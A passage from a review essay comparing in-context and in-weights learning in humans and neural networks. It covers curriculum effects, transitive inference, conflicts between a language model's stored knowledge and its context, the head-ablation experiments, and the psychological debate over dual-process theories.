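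Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026) raise a different difficulty in *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*. They found that study order can help a network that has no in-context learning. Their 207 participants learned to sort eight drawings of bugs into "good" and "bad". One feature, such as wing shape, gave the right answer for six bugs and the wrong answer for the other two. Everyone saw each bug equally often, but some people saw the two exceptions mainly at the end, some mainly at the beginning, and some throughout. The researchers also trained a separate small network on each participant's exact sequence of trials. These networks saw one bug at a time and had no context to learn from.

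The researchers then worked out which strategy each learner used on a final test without feedback. These are the shares that had learned both the rule and the exceptions:

| When the exceptions came | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly late | 65% | 51% |
| Throughout | 44% | 41% |
| Mainly early | 19% | 29% |

The researchers chose the networks' learning rate and noise to match people's average accuracy, so some of the resemblance results from that choice. Still, introducing exceptions late helped networks learn them in 34 of the 35 settings the researchers tried.

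The proposed explanation is that learners settle on the simple rule first and stop representing the features it doesn't need. In a network, those features then produce only weak error signals, which makes it hard to learn that they matter. Raising the share of exceptions late in training helps the network recover them. People who saw the exceptions mainly at the start often ended up using only the rule, which is consistent with the idea that later learning overwrote the exceptions.

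These results don't contradict Russin and colleagues' experiments, because introducing exceptions gradually isn't the same as blocking by category. But they do show that benefiting from a well-chosen order isn't enough to identify in-context learning, in people or in networks. Order also doesn't always affect people and networks in the same way. In Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield's experiment, people benefited from seeing varied examples first, but transformers didn't.

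## What happens when memory and context disagree?

When a message says that ◊ means 4, a network only has to copy the answer, but context often gives an answer less directly. Suppose someone reads that a dog is heavier than a cow and that a cow is heavier than a horse, and then has to say whether the dog or the horse is heavier according to those statements. They can recall "horse" at once, but they have to combine the two statements to reach "dog".

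Researchers who study language models call a disagreement between a model's stored knowledge and its context a knowledge conflict. *That's Deprecated!* (2025), a paper on code generation, treats the answer a model gives without any context as its stored answer. Researchers therefore have to know that answer before they can identify a conflict, and not every study has checked it carefully.

In their 2026 study of transitive inference, Russin and colleagues tested people, small transformers and large language models on cases where memory conflicts with an answer that takes several steps to work out from the context.

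### Five people in order of height

Suppose Ann is taller than Bob, Bob than Cat, Cat than Dan, and Dan than Eve. Someone who has known these people for years may have stored roughly how tall each one is, and can tell whether Bob is taller than Dan by comparing their stored ranks. The researchers call this the geometric strategy, because the ranks lie in order along a line in the learner's internal representations. Someone who has just read the four statements can instead reason that Bob is taller than Cat, who is taller than Dan. The researchers call this the algebraic strategy, because the same rule works for any names, as algebra works for any value of x.

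The symbolic distance, d, is the number of relations between two items, so it is 1 for Bob and Cat and 4 for Ann and Eve. Stored ranks are imprecise. If each comparison includes a random error from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the probability of a correct answer is

Φ(d/σ)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value.

For the algebraic strategy, suppose the learner has time for between one and five steps, each number being equally likely, and guesses if time runs out. Neighbours need no steps, because a statement already gives the answer. Other pairs need d steps, so the probability of finishing is f = (6 − d)/5, and the probability of a correct answer is f + (1 − f)/2. (The published model also allows the learner to set off in the wrong direction.) With σ = 3, the researchers' own illustrative value, the two strategies give:

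| Question | Distance | Comparing stored ranks | Following the relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob or Cat? | 1 | 63% | 100% |
| Bob or Dan? | 2 | 75% | 90% |
| Ann or Dan? | 3 | 84% | 80% |
| Ann or Eve? | 4 | 91% | 70% |

Psychologists have long called the pattern in the third column the symbolic distance effect, and have found it in people, monkeys and other animals. It also appears in small transformers trained only on comparisons of neighbouring items, according to *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (2025). In *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, Nishit Singh (2026) found ordered representations in a pretrained language model too, with sizes and digits along a line and months in a circle.

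Storing ranks is only worthwhile if the same ordering comes up often. Let c_L be the cost of learning an ordering and c_I the cost of one step of inference. For Q questions about one ordering, the costs are

stored ranks: c_L + c_I × Q

following relations: c_I × Q × (average distance)

The average distance between two people in an ordering of five is 2. With the values in the researchers' illustration, c_L = 160 and c_I = 1, answering Q questions takes 160 + Q units of effort if the learner stores the ranks and 2Q if it follows the relations, so storing takes less effort after 160 questions. A learner that sees each ordering only once should not store any of them.

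### Distance helps memory and hurts reasoning

Russin and colleagues' first experiment, with 40 people, showed both patterns. People judged which of two objects some aliens preferred, either from memory or, for new objects, from clues on the screen. According to the fitted curves, a typical participant's accuracy from memory rose from about 74% for neighbouring objects to 92% for objects six apart. With new objects, accuracy fell from about 94% to 70% and the time per answer rose from roughly 5 to 15 seconds.

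People could have turned the clues into a ranking before answering, which would have made distant pairs easier. The results suggest that most didn't. Of the 40 people, 39 took longer over distant pairs of new objects, but only 22 showed the opposite effects on accuracy in the two tests.

The small transformers also showed opposite effects, but the researchers had trained them to write out the relations one step at a time, and the result partly depends on that choice. With three of the four ways of writing out the steps, distant pairs needed more steps than close ones. With the fourth, in which the network wrote down each new conclusion instead of copying the relations, distant pairs needed slightly fewer.

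The large language models are a better test because nobody trained them for this task. The 22 models had downloadable weights and between 1 and 70 billion parameters. They compared familiar items, such as countries by population and animals by weight, and then people with common first names, whose order of height was arbitrary. Four models did no better than chance on the familiar items. Fifteen of the other 18 were more accurate on familiar items that were further apart in the order, but less accurate on names that were further apart.

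The models answered directly, without writing out any reasoning. That makes the decline with distance more surprising, because a transformer processes every relation in the prompt before it answers. Russin and colleagues suggest that a single pass through a fixed number of layers may not allow enough steps in a row.

### When the statements contradict what people know

Psychologists use the term content effect when what people already believe about a subject changes how well they reason about it. The two strategies together can produce one. Suppose a learner answers from the context if it finishes the steps in time, and otherwise from memory. The probability of an answer that fits the context is then

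f + (1 − f) × Φ(d/σ) if the context agrees with memory

f + (1 − f) × (1 − Φ(d/σ)) if the context reverses it

With the same numbers as before, this gives:

| Distance | Context agrees | Context reversed | Reversed, no time to reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 85% | 25% |
| 3 | 94% | 66% | 16% |
| 4 | 95% | 45% | 9% |

The second experiment tested this with animals. For each question, people read eight statements in scrambled order, such as "The horse is heavier than the dog", and judged from them which of two animals was heavier. For 49 people the statements were true. For the other 50, the statements put the animals in a shuffled order, so the correct answer agreed with the real world on half of the questions. A typical person got about 98% right with true statements and 79% with shuffled ones. Accuracy rose with distance in the first group and fell in the second.

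In the shuffled group, prior knowledge made a large difference to accuracy. For pairs of neighbouring animals, people were right 95% of the time when the answer agreed with the real world and 76% when it didn't. For more distant pairs, the figures were 83–87% and 56–61%.

The group with true statements usually took about 1.9 seconds to answer, compared with 10.3 seconds in the shuffled group. Nobody can read eight statements in two seconds, so many of these people must have been answering from memory. To stop language models from answering from memory, *MemoReason* (2026) replaces the familiar names in a document with invented ones, without changing the question or the steps to the answer.

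Twelve people in the shuffled group quit and the researchers excluded 17 more for answering at chance, compared with two and one in the other group. This imbalance could have distorted the comparison, but the main differences remained significant when the researchers included the people who had answered at chance.

The 40 people in the first experiment also took a conflict test, in which the clues reversed the order they had learned. They followed the clues 72.5% of the time, and less often for distant pairs. The instructions had emphasised the clues, so this result doesn't show which source people would trust without that emphasis. Individual answers are also hard to interpret because there were only two options, so a failed attempt to follow the clues looks the same as a decision to rely on memory.

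The small transformers were trained on one ordering much more often than on the others. When the context reversed that ordering and the networks had to answer immediately, they mostly gave the trained answer for any pair that wasn't adjacent. They followed the context more often as they wrote out more steps, and pairs farther apart in the ordering needed more steps.

The language models were explicitly told to use only the comparisons in the prompt. Their immediate answers were still more accurate when those comparisons matched the real-world order than when they reversed it in 81 of 110 cases. Each case was one model tested on one type of familiar item. The better a model knew the real order, the worse it tended to do with the reversed one. More reasoning improved accuracy on reversed contexts in 98 of the 110 cases. In 89 cases, the model gained at least 10 percentage points after writing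 up to 1,024 tokens.

However, large models' accuracy on reversed contexts rarely fell far below 50%, so the conflict mostly seems to have made them guess. The small networks, by contrast, confidently gave the old answer.

Memory can also interfere with the reasoning itself. In one problem with the populations of American states reversed, Qwen2.5-32B had to decide whether New York was larger than Alabama. It correctly linked New York to Texas and Kansas to Alabama, then joined the two chains with "Texas > Kansas". This is true in the real world but was not in the prompt, and it led to the wrong answer. People make similar mistakes, accepting believable but invalid arguments more often when they have to answer quickly. They still do so to some extent when they take their time and reason aloud.

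### Switching off one strategy at a time

Behaviour alone can't show whether the two strategies use different parts of a network, so Russin and colleagues tried to disable each one separately. An item's rank lies along a direction u in the list of activations, h, that represents the item. Leaving out a rescaling step, the intervention is

a = u·h

new h = h + (g − 1)au

Setting g to 1 changes nothing, setting it to 0 removes the rank, and setting it to −1 reverses the order. For example, if h is (3, 2) and u is (1, 0), then a is 3. Setting g to 0 then gives (0, 2), which removes the rank and keeps the other information.

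Erasing the rank impaired answers from memory but left answers after reasoning largely intact. In the small networks, it also removed the tendency to give the old answer when the context was reversed.

To disable reasoning from context, the researchers identified attention heads that focused on the relevant statements while the model wrote out its steps. They replaced each head's output with its average output, which removed information about the particular problem. They did this to two of the 32 heads in each small network and to 32 of the 4,096 heads in Qwen3-32B. Accuracy after reasoning fell sharply in the small networks and also fell in Qwen3-32B, but answers from memory hardly changed. Erasing a random direction or disabling random heads had little effect in these tests.

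Neuropsychologists call it a double dissociation when one kind of damage impairs only the first of two tasks and another kind impairs only the second. If only one of the tasks were ever impaired, it might simply be the harder one. It's more difficult to explain both impairments that way.

The evidence is clearer in the small networks than in Qwen3-32B. Reversing the rank direction in the small networks reversed their answers, but in Qwen3-32B it only reduced accuracy. When the researchers wrote a new ordering along the same direction, Qwen3-32B's immediate answers shifted only slightly towards it. So Qwen3-32B needs this direction to answer from memory, but it probably also stores the order elsewhere.

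Russin and colleagues compare these results with the effects of brain damage. In a 1999 study by Waltz and colleagues, patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex couldn't put names in order when the statements were scrambled, a deficit resembling that of the networks without their context-reading heads. In a 1997 study, damage to the hippocampus impaired rats' inferences about relations they had learned, similar to the deficit in networks without a rank direction. These parallels are only in behaviour, and a brain region contains far more than one direction or a few attention heads.

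They also draw on an experiment by Frank and colleagues (2006) with midazolam, a drug that temporarily impairs explicit memory (the kind people can consciously recall) but not implicit memory. People received either midazolam or a comparison treatment before they learned an ordering of five items. The midazolam group later did better on pairs they hadn't studied. With only 11 people in each group and p = 0.03, the size of the effect is very uncertain.

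If the result is right, relying on explicit memory and reasoning during learning may reduce gradual learning. To imitate this, Russin and colleagues disabled the context-reading heads while their neural networks learned one ordering. The networks became better at answering from memory about pairs they hadn't trained on, and worse at using new contexts. This fits the competition over errors described earlier.

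These results call for caution because the researchers chose the training settings after looking at three of the ten networks, although most of the other seven showed the same pattern. Disabling random heads also helped somewhat, and it hurt the use of context about as much. The biological parallels also don't fit together neatly. Explicit memory in people depends heavily on the hippocampus, so it's odd that damage there impairs inferences in rats while a drug that impairs explicit memory improves inferences in people.

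### Earlier searches for a switch

Research into which parts of a language model settle conflicts between memory and context began with simple facts. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) used prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland?" They paired each of 248 countries with the capitals of the others. Models gave the true capital more often when the country was common in the training data, and larger models gave it more often overall.

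In the 1.4-billion-parameter version of Pythia, Yu and colleagues found a single attention head that promoted the true capital over the one given in the prompt. Multiplying its values by −0.7 raised the share of answers that followed the prompt from 26% to 86% and reduced true answers from 43% to 4%. Getting the model to give the true answer more often was much harder. The head dealt specifically with geography, and the same change didn't work on other kinds of facts.

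*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin et al., 2024) tested GPT-2 on prompts like "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model gave the false answer 96% of the time. Two attention heads favoured the true answer, Apple, mainly by attending to "Google" and making it less likely. When the researchers multiplied this attention by five, true answers rose from 4% to 50%. In this case stored knowledge prevailed partly because the model suppressed copying, so one can't simply assign memory to the feed-forward blocks and context to attention.

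In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) repeated the original experiments. When the false statement was left out, GPT-2's most likely answer was the true one for only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts. For the rest, it wasn't clear that the model had stored the fact at all. After they removed unsuitable prompts, the main results held in GPT-2 and a larger Pythia model. But in Llama 3.1 8B, changing the most influential attention heads raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%.

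Changing the prompt's wording was about as effective as changing the heads. When Dotsinski and colleagues replaced the repeated sentence with a question, GPT-2's share of true answers rose from 5% to nearly 50%. The original prompts had made the model more likely to repeat the ending of the earlier sentence. Many were also about products such as the "Nintendo DS Lite", whose names contain the answer. For most other subjects, changing the two heads still left the false answer more likely than the true one.

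Other researchers have had more success at steering models. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) identified separate memory heads and context heads, and could increase the use of either source by removing heads that favoured the other. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) found that these roles are less exclusive, because the same part of a model can contribute to the use of both sources. Its steering method accounts for this overlap and worked across six model architectures. The separation that Russin and colleagues found may therefore partly reflect their task, in which stored knowledge forms a single ordering and using the context requires written steps.

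*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026), the broadest recent test, repeated the capitals experiment on 31 models and added facts about athletes, books, companies and languages. Larger models again tended to rely more on memory. How common a country is had a clear effect in 17 models but none in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, perhaps because these two have seen enough text to know even rare countries well. Later training had no consistent effect. It reduced reliance on memory by about 13 percentage points in Qwen3 models and increased it by 21 in the instruction-following versions of Ministral-3.

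Small changes to the prompt could strongly affect whether a model answered from memory or from context. In Qwen3-14B, replacing the question with a sentence that began "Of course, the capital of" changed the share of memorised answers by 95 percentage points, although the paper's abstract puts the largest such effect at 80. Inserting a passage about plant cells between a false statement in the prompt and the question raised one Pythia model's use of the false statement from 29% to 93%. The same kind of passage had the opposite effect in many newer models. Results from one type of prompt therefore do not show whether a model generally relies on its memory or its context.

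Fouilhé and colleagues also asked each question without the false statement. Small models almost never gave the true author of a book when the prompt named a false one, but several of them couldn't name a single author correctly without the false statement either. Their results may therefore reflect missing knowledge rather than strong reliance on context.

### Which source ought to win?

A reader should accept "Here ◊ means 4" because it defines a symbol for the conversation, whereas "The capital of Poland is London" is a false claim about the world. Nothing in the capitals prompts shows whether the model should treat that claim as a correction, a mistake or a game, so neither "London" nor "Warsaw" is clearly a wrong answer.

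When the aim is to give the true answer, the better choice depends on how reliable each source is. Suppose memory and context disagree and exactly one of them is right. Let m be the probability that memory is right about this kind of question and r the probability that the source of the context is right. If their errors are independent, the probability that the context is right is

r(1 − m) / [r(1 − m) + (1 − r)m]

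For a well-known capital, m might be 0.99. If r is 0.9, the context has only about an 8% chance of being right. For the reigning football world champions, a model's knowledge may be out of date, so m might be 0.3. With the same source, the context now has a 95% chance of being right. In the example Fouilhé and colleagues give, Argentina held the title from 2022 until Spain won the 2026 final, so a model trained before the final needs to accept the answer in its context.

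By this standard, it makes sense for a model to rely more on memory for common countries, because it is more likely to be right about them. It does not make sense for wording and irrelevant text to have large effects. A passage about plant cells, for example, is not evidence of whether Poland has a new capital.

Models have more trouble with false context when it is convincing. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) argues that earlier studies disagreed partly because they used evidence of different quality. In one, models kept their stored answer 47% of the time when researchers only swapped a name in a passage. In another, models followed fluent false evidence 96% of the time. The paper also cites a finding that GPT-5.2's accuracy on questions that called for stored knowledge fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when the prompt contained a highly plausible passage that contradicted the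 right answer.

The right choice also depends on the task. A model summarizing a novel in which London is the capital of Poland should follow the novel. But if a model is answering a factual question and a web page in its context contains planted misinformation, it should rely on its stored knowledge. *Task Matters* (2025) tested both kinds of task and found that models did worse when they had to give answers that contradicted their stored knowledge, and that false passages misled them when they needed only that knowledge.

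More reasoning helped in Russin and colleagues' experiments because the instructions required correct answers to agree with the statements. If someone had planted the statements to mislead the model, following them more carefully would have taken it further from the truth. The model would also have needed to consider whether to believe the statements, which the instructions ruled out.

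## Do two strategies in one network amount to two processes?

By erasing rank information or switching off a few attention heads, Russin and colleagues could disable memory or reasoning separately within one network. Whether this makes them two processes depends on the standard we apply. The claim that one network implements both could mean that:

1. the network passes both the in-context test and the in-weights test,
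2. researchers can disable either strategy without disabling the other,
3. something in the network selects a strategy case by case, or
4. information can pass from one strategy to the other.

### Which findings meet which standard

Several kinds of network pass both tests. In another part of their 2026 study of transitive inference, Russin and colleagues trained small transformers on 100 orderings of the same items, with a cue showing which ordering applied. They varied the skew, α, from 0 to 10. With α between 2 and 4, the same networks remembered the common orderings and could also reason about new ones from context. In earlier experiments with other tasks, the best balance came at around α = 1 or required a mixture of two distributions, so no single skew is right for every task.

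The researchers also finetuned networks on up to ten orderings. Memory suffered more when the orderings ranked the same items differently than when each ordering had its own items, so conflict between the things to be remembered did more harm than their number.

We learn little about a network's internal mechanisms from its passing tests of both context use and stored knowledge. For part of their training, the two-layer networks of Singh and colleagues could use either the context or stored pairings, and both strategies relied on the same second layer.

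The best example of strategies that researchers can disable separately comes from Russin and colleagues' small networks. The evidence from Qwen3-32B is weaker, and researchers trying to steer other language models have found components that contribute to using both context and stored knowledge.

Case-by-case selection has the least support. Russin and colleagues assume that a learner will choose whichever strategy takes less effort, counting both learning and inference. But they never trained their small networks to weigh the effort of reasoning against accuracy, or tested whether the networks could. The researchers set the number of reasoning steps before each answer, which largely determined which strategy a network used. Malu and colleagues' finetuned models come closer to selecting for themselves, because they responded to how relevant an example was.

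Choosing between two strategies also doesn't require a separate mechanism. In Logan's theory of skill, counting and memory start together, and the faster one supplies the answer. Similarly, two circuits in a network can both add to the scores of the possible answers, and the larger contribution determines the answer. The resulting choice isn't necessarily sensible, since irrelevant wording has large effects on language models.

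A model can easily bring stored knowledge into its reasoning by writing down a fact it remembers, which is how "Texas > Kansas" got into a problem where it didn't belong. In the other direction, a deployed language model normally has nothing like consolidation, so what it works out from context reaches its weights only if someone finetunes the model.

### What a double dissociation can prove

The second standard relies on double dissociation. If one kind of damage impairs only memory and another impairs only reasoning from context, a difference in difficulty between the tasks cannot explain both results.

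Newell and Dunn (2008), in *Dimensions in data*, argue that it is a mistake to count underlying variables this way. (John Dunn also defends the single-process account of recognition memory.) The problem is that test scores needn't rise in proportion to whatever causes them. Here are some invented scores that depend only on how much a person has learned:

| Amount learned | Memory test | Context test |
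|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 50% | 50% |
| 2 units | 90% | 52% |
| 3 units | 92% | 90% |

A treatment that reduces learning from 3 units to 2 lowers the context test score by 38 points and the memory test score by only 2. A treatment that reduces it from 2 units to 1 lowers the memory test score by 40 points and the context test score by only 2. Both treatments change a single variable, the amount of learning, yet together their results look like a double dissociation.

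Newell and Dunn recommend state-trace analysis, in which researchers plot one score against the other and ignore how each relates to the treatment. In this example the three points lie on a single rising curve. According to *State-trace analysis*, researchers take a single curve as evidence for one process and multiple curves as evidence for more than one. The method assumes that each score either only rises or only falls as the underlying variable increases, although one score may rise while the other falls.

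This makes the opposite distance effects less conclusive than they look. In Russin and colleagues' first experiment with people, accuracy from memory rose with distance, while accuracy from context fell. Plotted against each other, these scores lie on a single falling curve, with distance as the only variable. The two-strategy theory predicted this pattern, which counts in its favour, but the pattern alone doesn't require two underlying variables.

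Even a double dissociation in which both kinds of damage start from the same intact network can fit one curve. Consider these invented scores:

| Condition | Memory test | Context test |
|---|---|---|
| Stored ranks erased | 55% | 90% |
| Intact | 90% | 90% |
| Context-reading heads disabled | 90% | 55% |
| Untrained | 50% | 50% |

A single variable, how much the network relies on memory rather than context, could explain the top three rows. Both scores would be high at intermediate values, and a different one would drop at each extreme. This variable can't explain the untrained network, because no value makes both scores low. Both scores rise from the untrained network to the intact one, instead of moving in opposite directions as they do from the first row to the third.

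John Dunn and Kim Kirsner called this combination a reversed association. Kadlec and van Rooij accept it as sufficient evidence of at least two underlying processes. Russin and colleagues' small networks should show it, since any network does badly on both tests before training.

But two processes in this sense may just be two quantities that vary separately, and both can belong to the same mechanism. In Singh and colleagues' mathematical model, the strength of in-context learning is a × b × c and the strength of the hybrid strategy is d × b × c. Both strategies work if all four parts are 1. Setting a to zero disables only in-context learning, setting d to zero disables only the hybrid strategy, and setting b to zero disables both. The model therefore produces a reversed association even though the strategies share two of their three parts.

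Some advocates of state-trace analysis agree that it can't distinguish two variables in one system from two systems. To tell these apart, researchers have to examine the mechanism, which is much easier in a network than in a brain.

### Do the features belong together?

Psychologists have argued about a different problem with dual-process theories, many of which give each process a long list of features. One process is supposed to be fast, automatic and unconscious, for example, and the other slow, controlled and conscious. Keren and Schul (2009), in *Two Is Not Always Better Than One*, question whether such theories are coherent and whether the evidence supports them. Their main objection is that the listed features don't always occur together. Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer point out that six features with two values each allow 2⁶ = 64 combinations, while a strict two-system theory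 predicts only two of them.

Melnikoff and Bargh (2018), in *The Insidious Number Two*, make the same objection about four features: whether a process is conscious, efficient, intentional and controllable. They argue that nobody has shown that these features correlate. One of their examples, quoted in the essay *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning*, is a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. When asked what the ball costs, people first think of 10 cents, although the right answer is 5. They can't stop themselves from thinking of 10 cents, so the process is uncontrollable. But they think of it only if they are trying to solve the puzzle, so it is also intentional. The usual lists put uncontrollable and intentional on opposite sides.

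Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, had already conceded much of this. They admit that lists of features, including their own earlier ones, misled people, and they now avoid the terms System 1 and System 2, which suggest exactly two systems in the brain. They still distinguish Type 1 from Type 2 processing, but define the distinction by only a few features. Type 1 processing is autonomous, meaning it runs whenever something triggers it and makes little demand on working memory. Type 2 processing depends on working memory and lets people keep what they suppose separate from what they believe, which Stanovich calls cognitive decoupling. Speed and the other listed features are typical correlates, so a fast Type 2 process would not refute the theory.

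Melnikoff and Bargh reply that a defining feature would predict nothing if it correlated with nothing else. They also quote recent passages in which defenders of the theory still describe Type 1 processing as fast and effortless. The first point overstates the case against Evans and Stanovich, whose definition predicts that Type 2 reasoning will suffer when people have to hold something else in working memory. But it is reasonable to expect a theory to specify which features should go together, and when.

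Evans and Stanovich's evidence includes experiments on belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. In three experiments from 1983, people had to say whether a conclusion followed from two statements. They accepted 89% of valid arguments with believable conclusions and 56% of those with unbelievable ones. For invalid arguments, the figures were 71% and 10%. Evans and Stanovich agree with Kruglanski and Gigerenzer that such results show two influences on the answer but do not show that there are two processes.

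They put more weight on what happens under time pressure, when people become less logical and more influenced by belief. If time pressure only made the task harder, we would expect people to guess more, which should weaken both influences. This is a good argument against explaining the result by general difficulty. But it doesn't rule out a single quantity that sets the balance between belief and logic, so their case also needs the other evidence they cite, from brain imaging and from differences between people.

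### A debate worth leaving?

De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, criticises the assumption, which he calls exclusivity, that people can reach some answers only through deliberation. Suppose a red marble wins a prize, and you can draw from a tray with 1 red marble out of 10 or from one with 9 out of 100. Many people choose the larger tray because it has more red marbles, although the smaller one gives a better chance of winning. Traditional theories assume that intuition favours the larger tray and that only deliberation can correct it. De Neys finds no solid evidence for exclusivity in research on logic, morality or cooperation. In one analysis of many cooperation studies, for example, limiting deliberation increased prosocial choices by only 3.1% on average.

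Exclusivity also makes it hard to explain how people know when to deliberate. If people could tell that their first answer was wrong only by deliberating, they would have to deliberate to find out whether they needed to.

De Neys considers this criticism independent of whether there are one or two processes. In *On Dual- and Single-Process Models of Thinking* (2021), he argues that no good evidence settles that question and that psychologists should stop debating it, because the answer wouldn't matter to them. Dewey replies that it would matter if the question were whether thinking uses one or two types of algorithm. In *Analytic Engagement and the Perils of Reframing the Dual- and Single-Process Models*, De Neys doubts that this kind of reframing will resolve the debate.

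Dewey's question is at least easier to study in a neural network, where researchers can examine and change the algorithm directly.

### Separate mechanisms, shared parts

In networks, the best evidence for two processes is separable mechanisms together with opposite distance effects. The distance effects alone can't prove that there are two processes, but the causal experiments supply the missing evidence. The best evidence for a continuum is that strategies can share circuits, as in Singh and colleagues' networks, and that some strategies are hybrids, which use the context to narrow the options and stored knowledge to choose between them. These findings come from different networks and tasks, so both can be right. Two strategies can also use separable mechanisms in one layer and shared ones in the next.

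Even if everything in a network is the same kind of calculation, the network could still contain two processes. In a similar debate about human reasoning, Kruglanski and Gigerenzer argued that intuition and deliberation both follow rules, and Evans and Stanovich answered that two different mechanisms can both follow rules. Likewise, attention and feed-forward blocks both compare an input with keys and add up values, but only attention computes those keys and values from the context.

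The criticism about bundled features applies more strongly to networks. Either process can take one step or several, and whether a network follows rules or learns better from blocked examples depends on its training, so none of these features should define in-context or in-weights learning. The two differ in whether the network still gives the same answer when the context is removed.

That definition doesn't match the one for Type 1 and Type 2 processing. An induction head that copies whatever followed an earlier ◊ looks autonomous, which makes it seem more like Type 1. The nearest thing to Type 2 is written reasoning from statements that contradict a model's stored knowledge, because the model has to keep that knowledge separate from the statements. Qwen2.5-32B failed to do this when it used a real fact about Texas in an imaginary ordering.

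A network uses its weights both to recall stored knowledge and to process its context, so erasing them all would remove both abilities. The useful contrast is therefore between retrieving an answer from stored knowledge and computing one from the context, and the network had to learn how to do both.

The two processes are unequal because learning to use context requires changing the network's weights, while a network can store facts without ever learning to use context. This dependence also explains why the ability to use context can fade, and why a network trained on one kind of problem may fail on another. Context can supply new information without further training, but the network can only use it in ways it has already learned.

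### Keeping the economy of one system

Psychologists who study how people learn categories have a similar dispute. Some favour a single system that relies on similarity and selective attention, because it is simpler. Others cite double dissociations, including the opposite effects of study order, as evidence for separate verbal and procedural systems. In *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks*, Russin and colleagues propose that a single network can explain the double dissociations while "arguably" keeping the simplicity of a single-system theory. Both sets of properties emerge from training one network, so the theory doesn't need a separate system for each.

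The single-network account can explain some findings that are hard to explain with two independent modules. Brain imaging has found considerable overlap between the regions active in rule-based and other category tasks, as one would expect if both processes run throughout the same network. Some evidence also suggests that children have particular trouble with rule-based categories but do as well as adults when the members of a category merely resemble one another. This fits a learner that can change its weights from the start but needs long experience to become good at inferring rules. Neither finding rules out two separate systems, since they could share some brain regions and one could mature later than the other.

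The claim of simplicity is harder to accept. The network for the category task had more than 100,000 weights, and it learned best from blocked examples because of metalearning. A two-system theory assumes that one system works best with blocked examples, whereas Russin and colleagues assume a training history that produces the same advantage. Their assumption is more informative, because researchers could check whether people's experience has the required structure. Until someone does, the theory only replaces an assumption about the learner's design with one about its past.

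The term "one network" also applies only loosely, because the researchers used a four-layer network for categories and a twelve-layer network for locations. Their results show what one type of network can do rather than what a single trained network does.

Their later study concludes that the two strategies depend on largely independent mechanisms, which further complicates the idea of a single system. The two papers are compatible if "one system" means the network and its training procedure, and "two" means the mechanisms that training builds. A person's brain might develop in a similar way. Russin and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are probably too uniform to be realistic, and speculate that in people the ability to learn from context becomes partly concentrated in the prefrontal cortex, which is good at holding information over time. If so, a single-system theory could explain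 how the two abilities arise, while a two-system theory could describe the adult brain more accurately.
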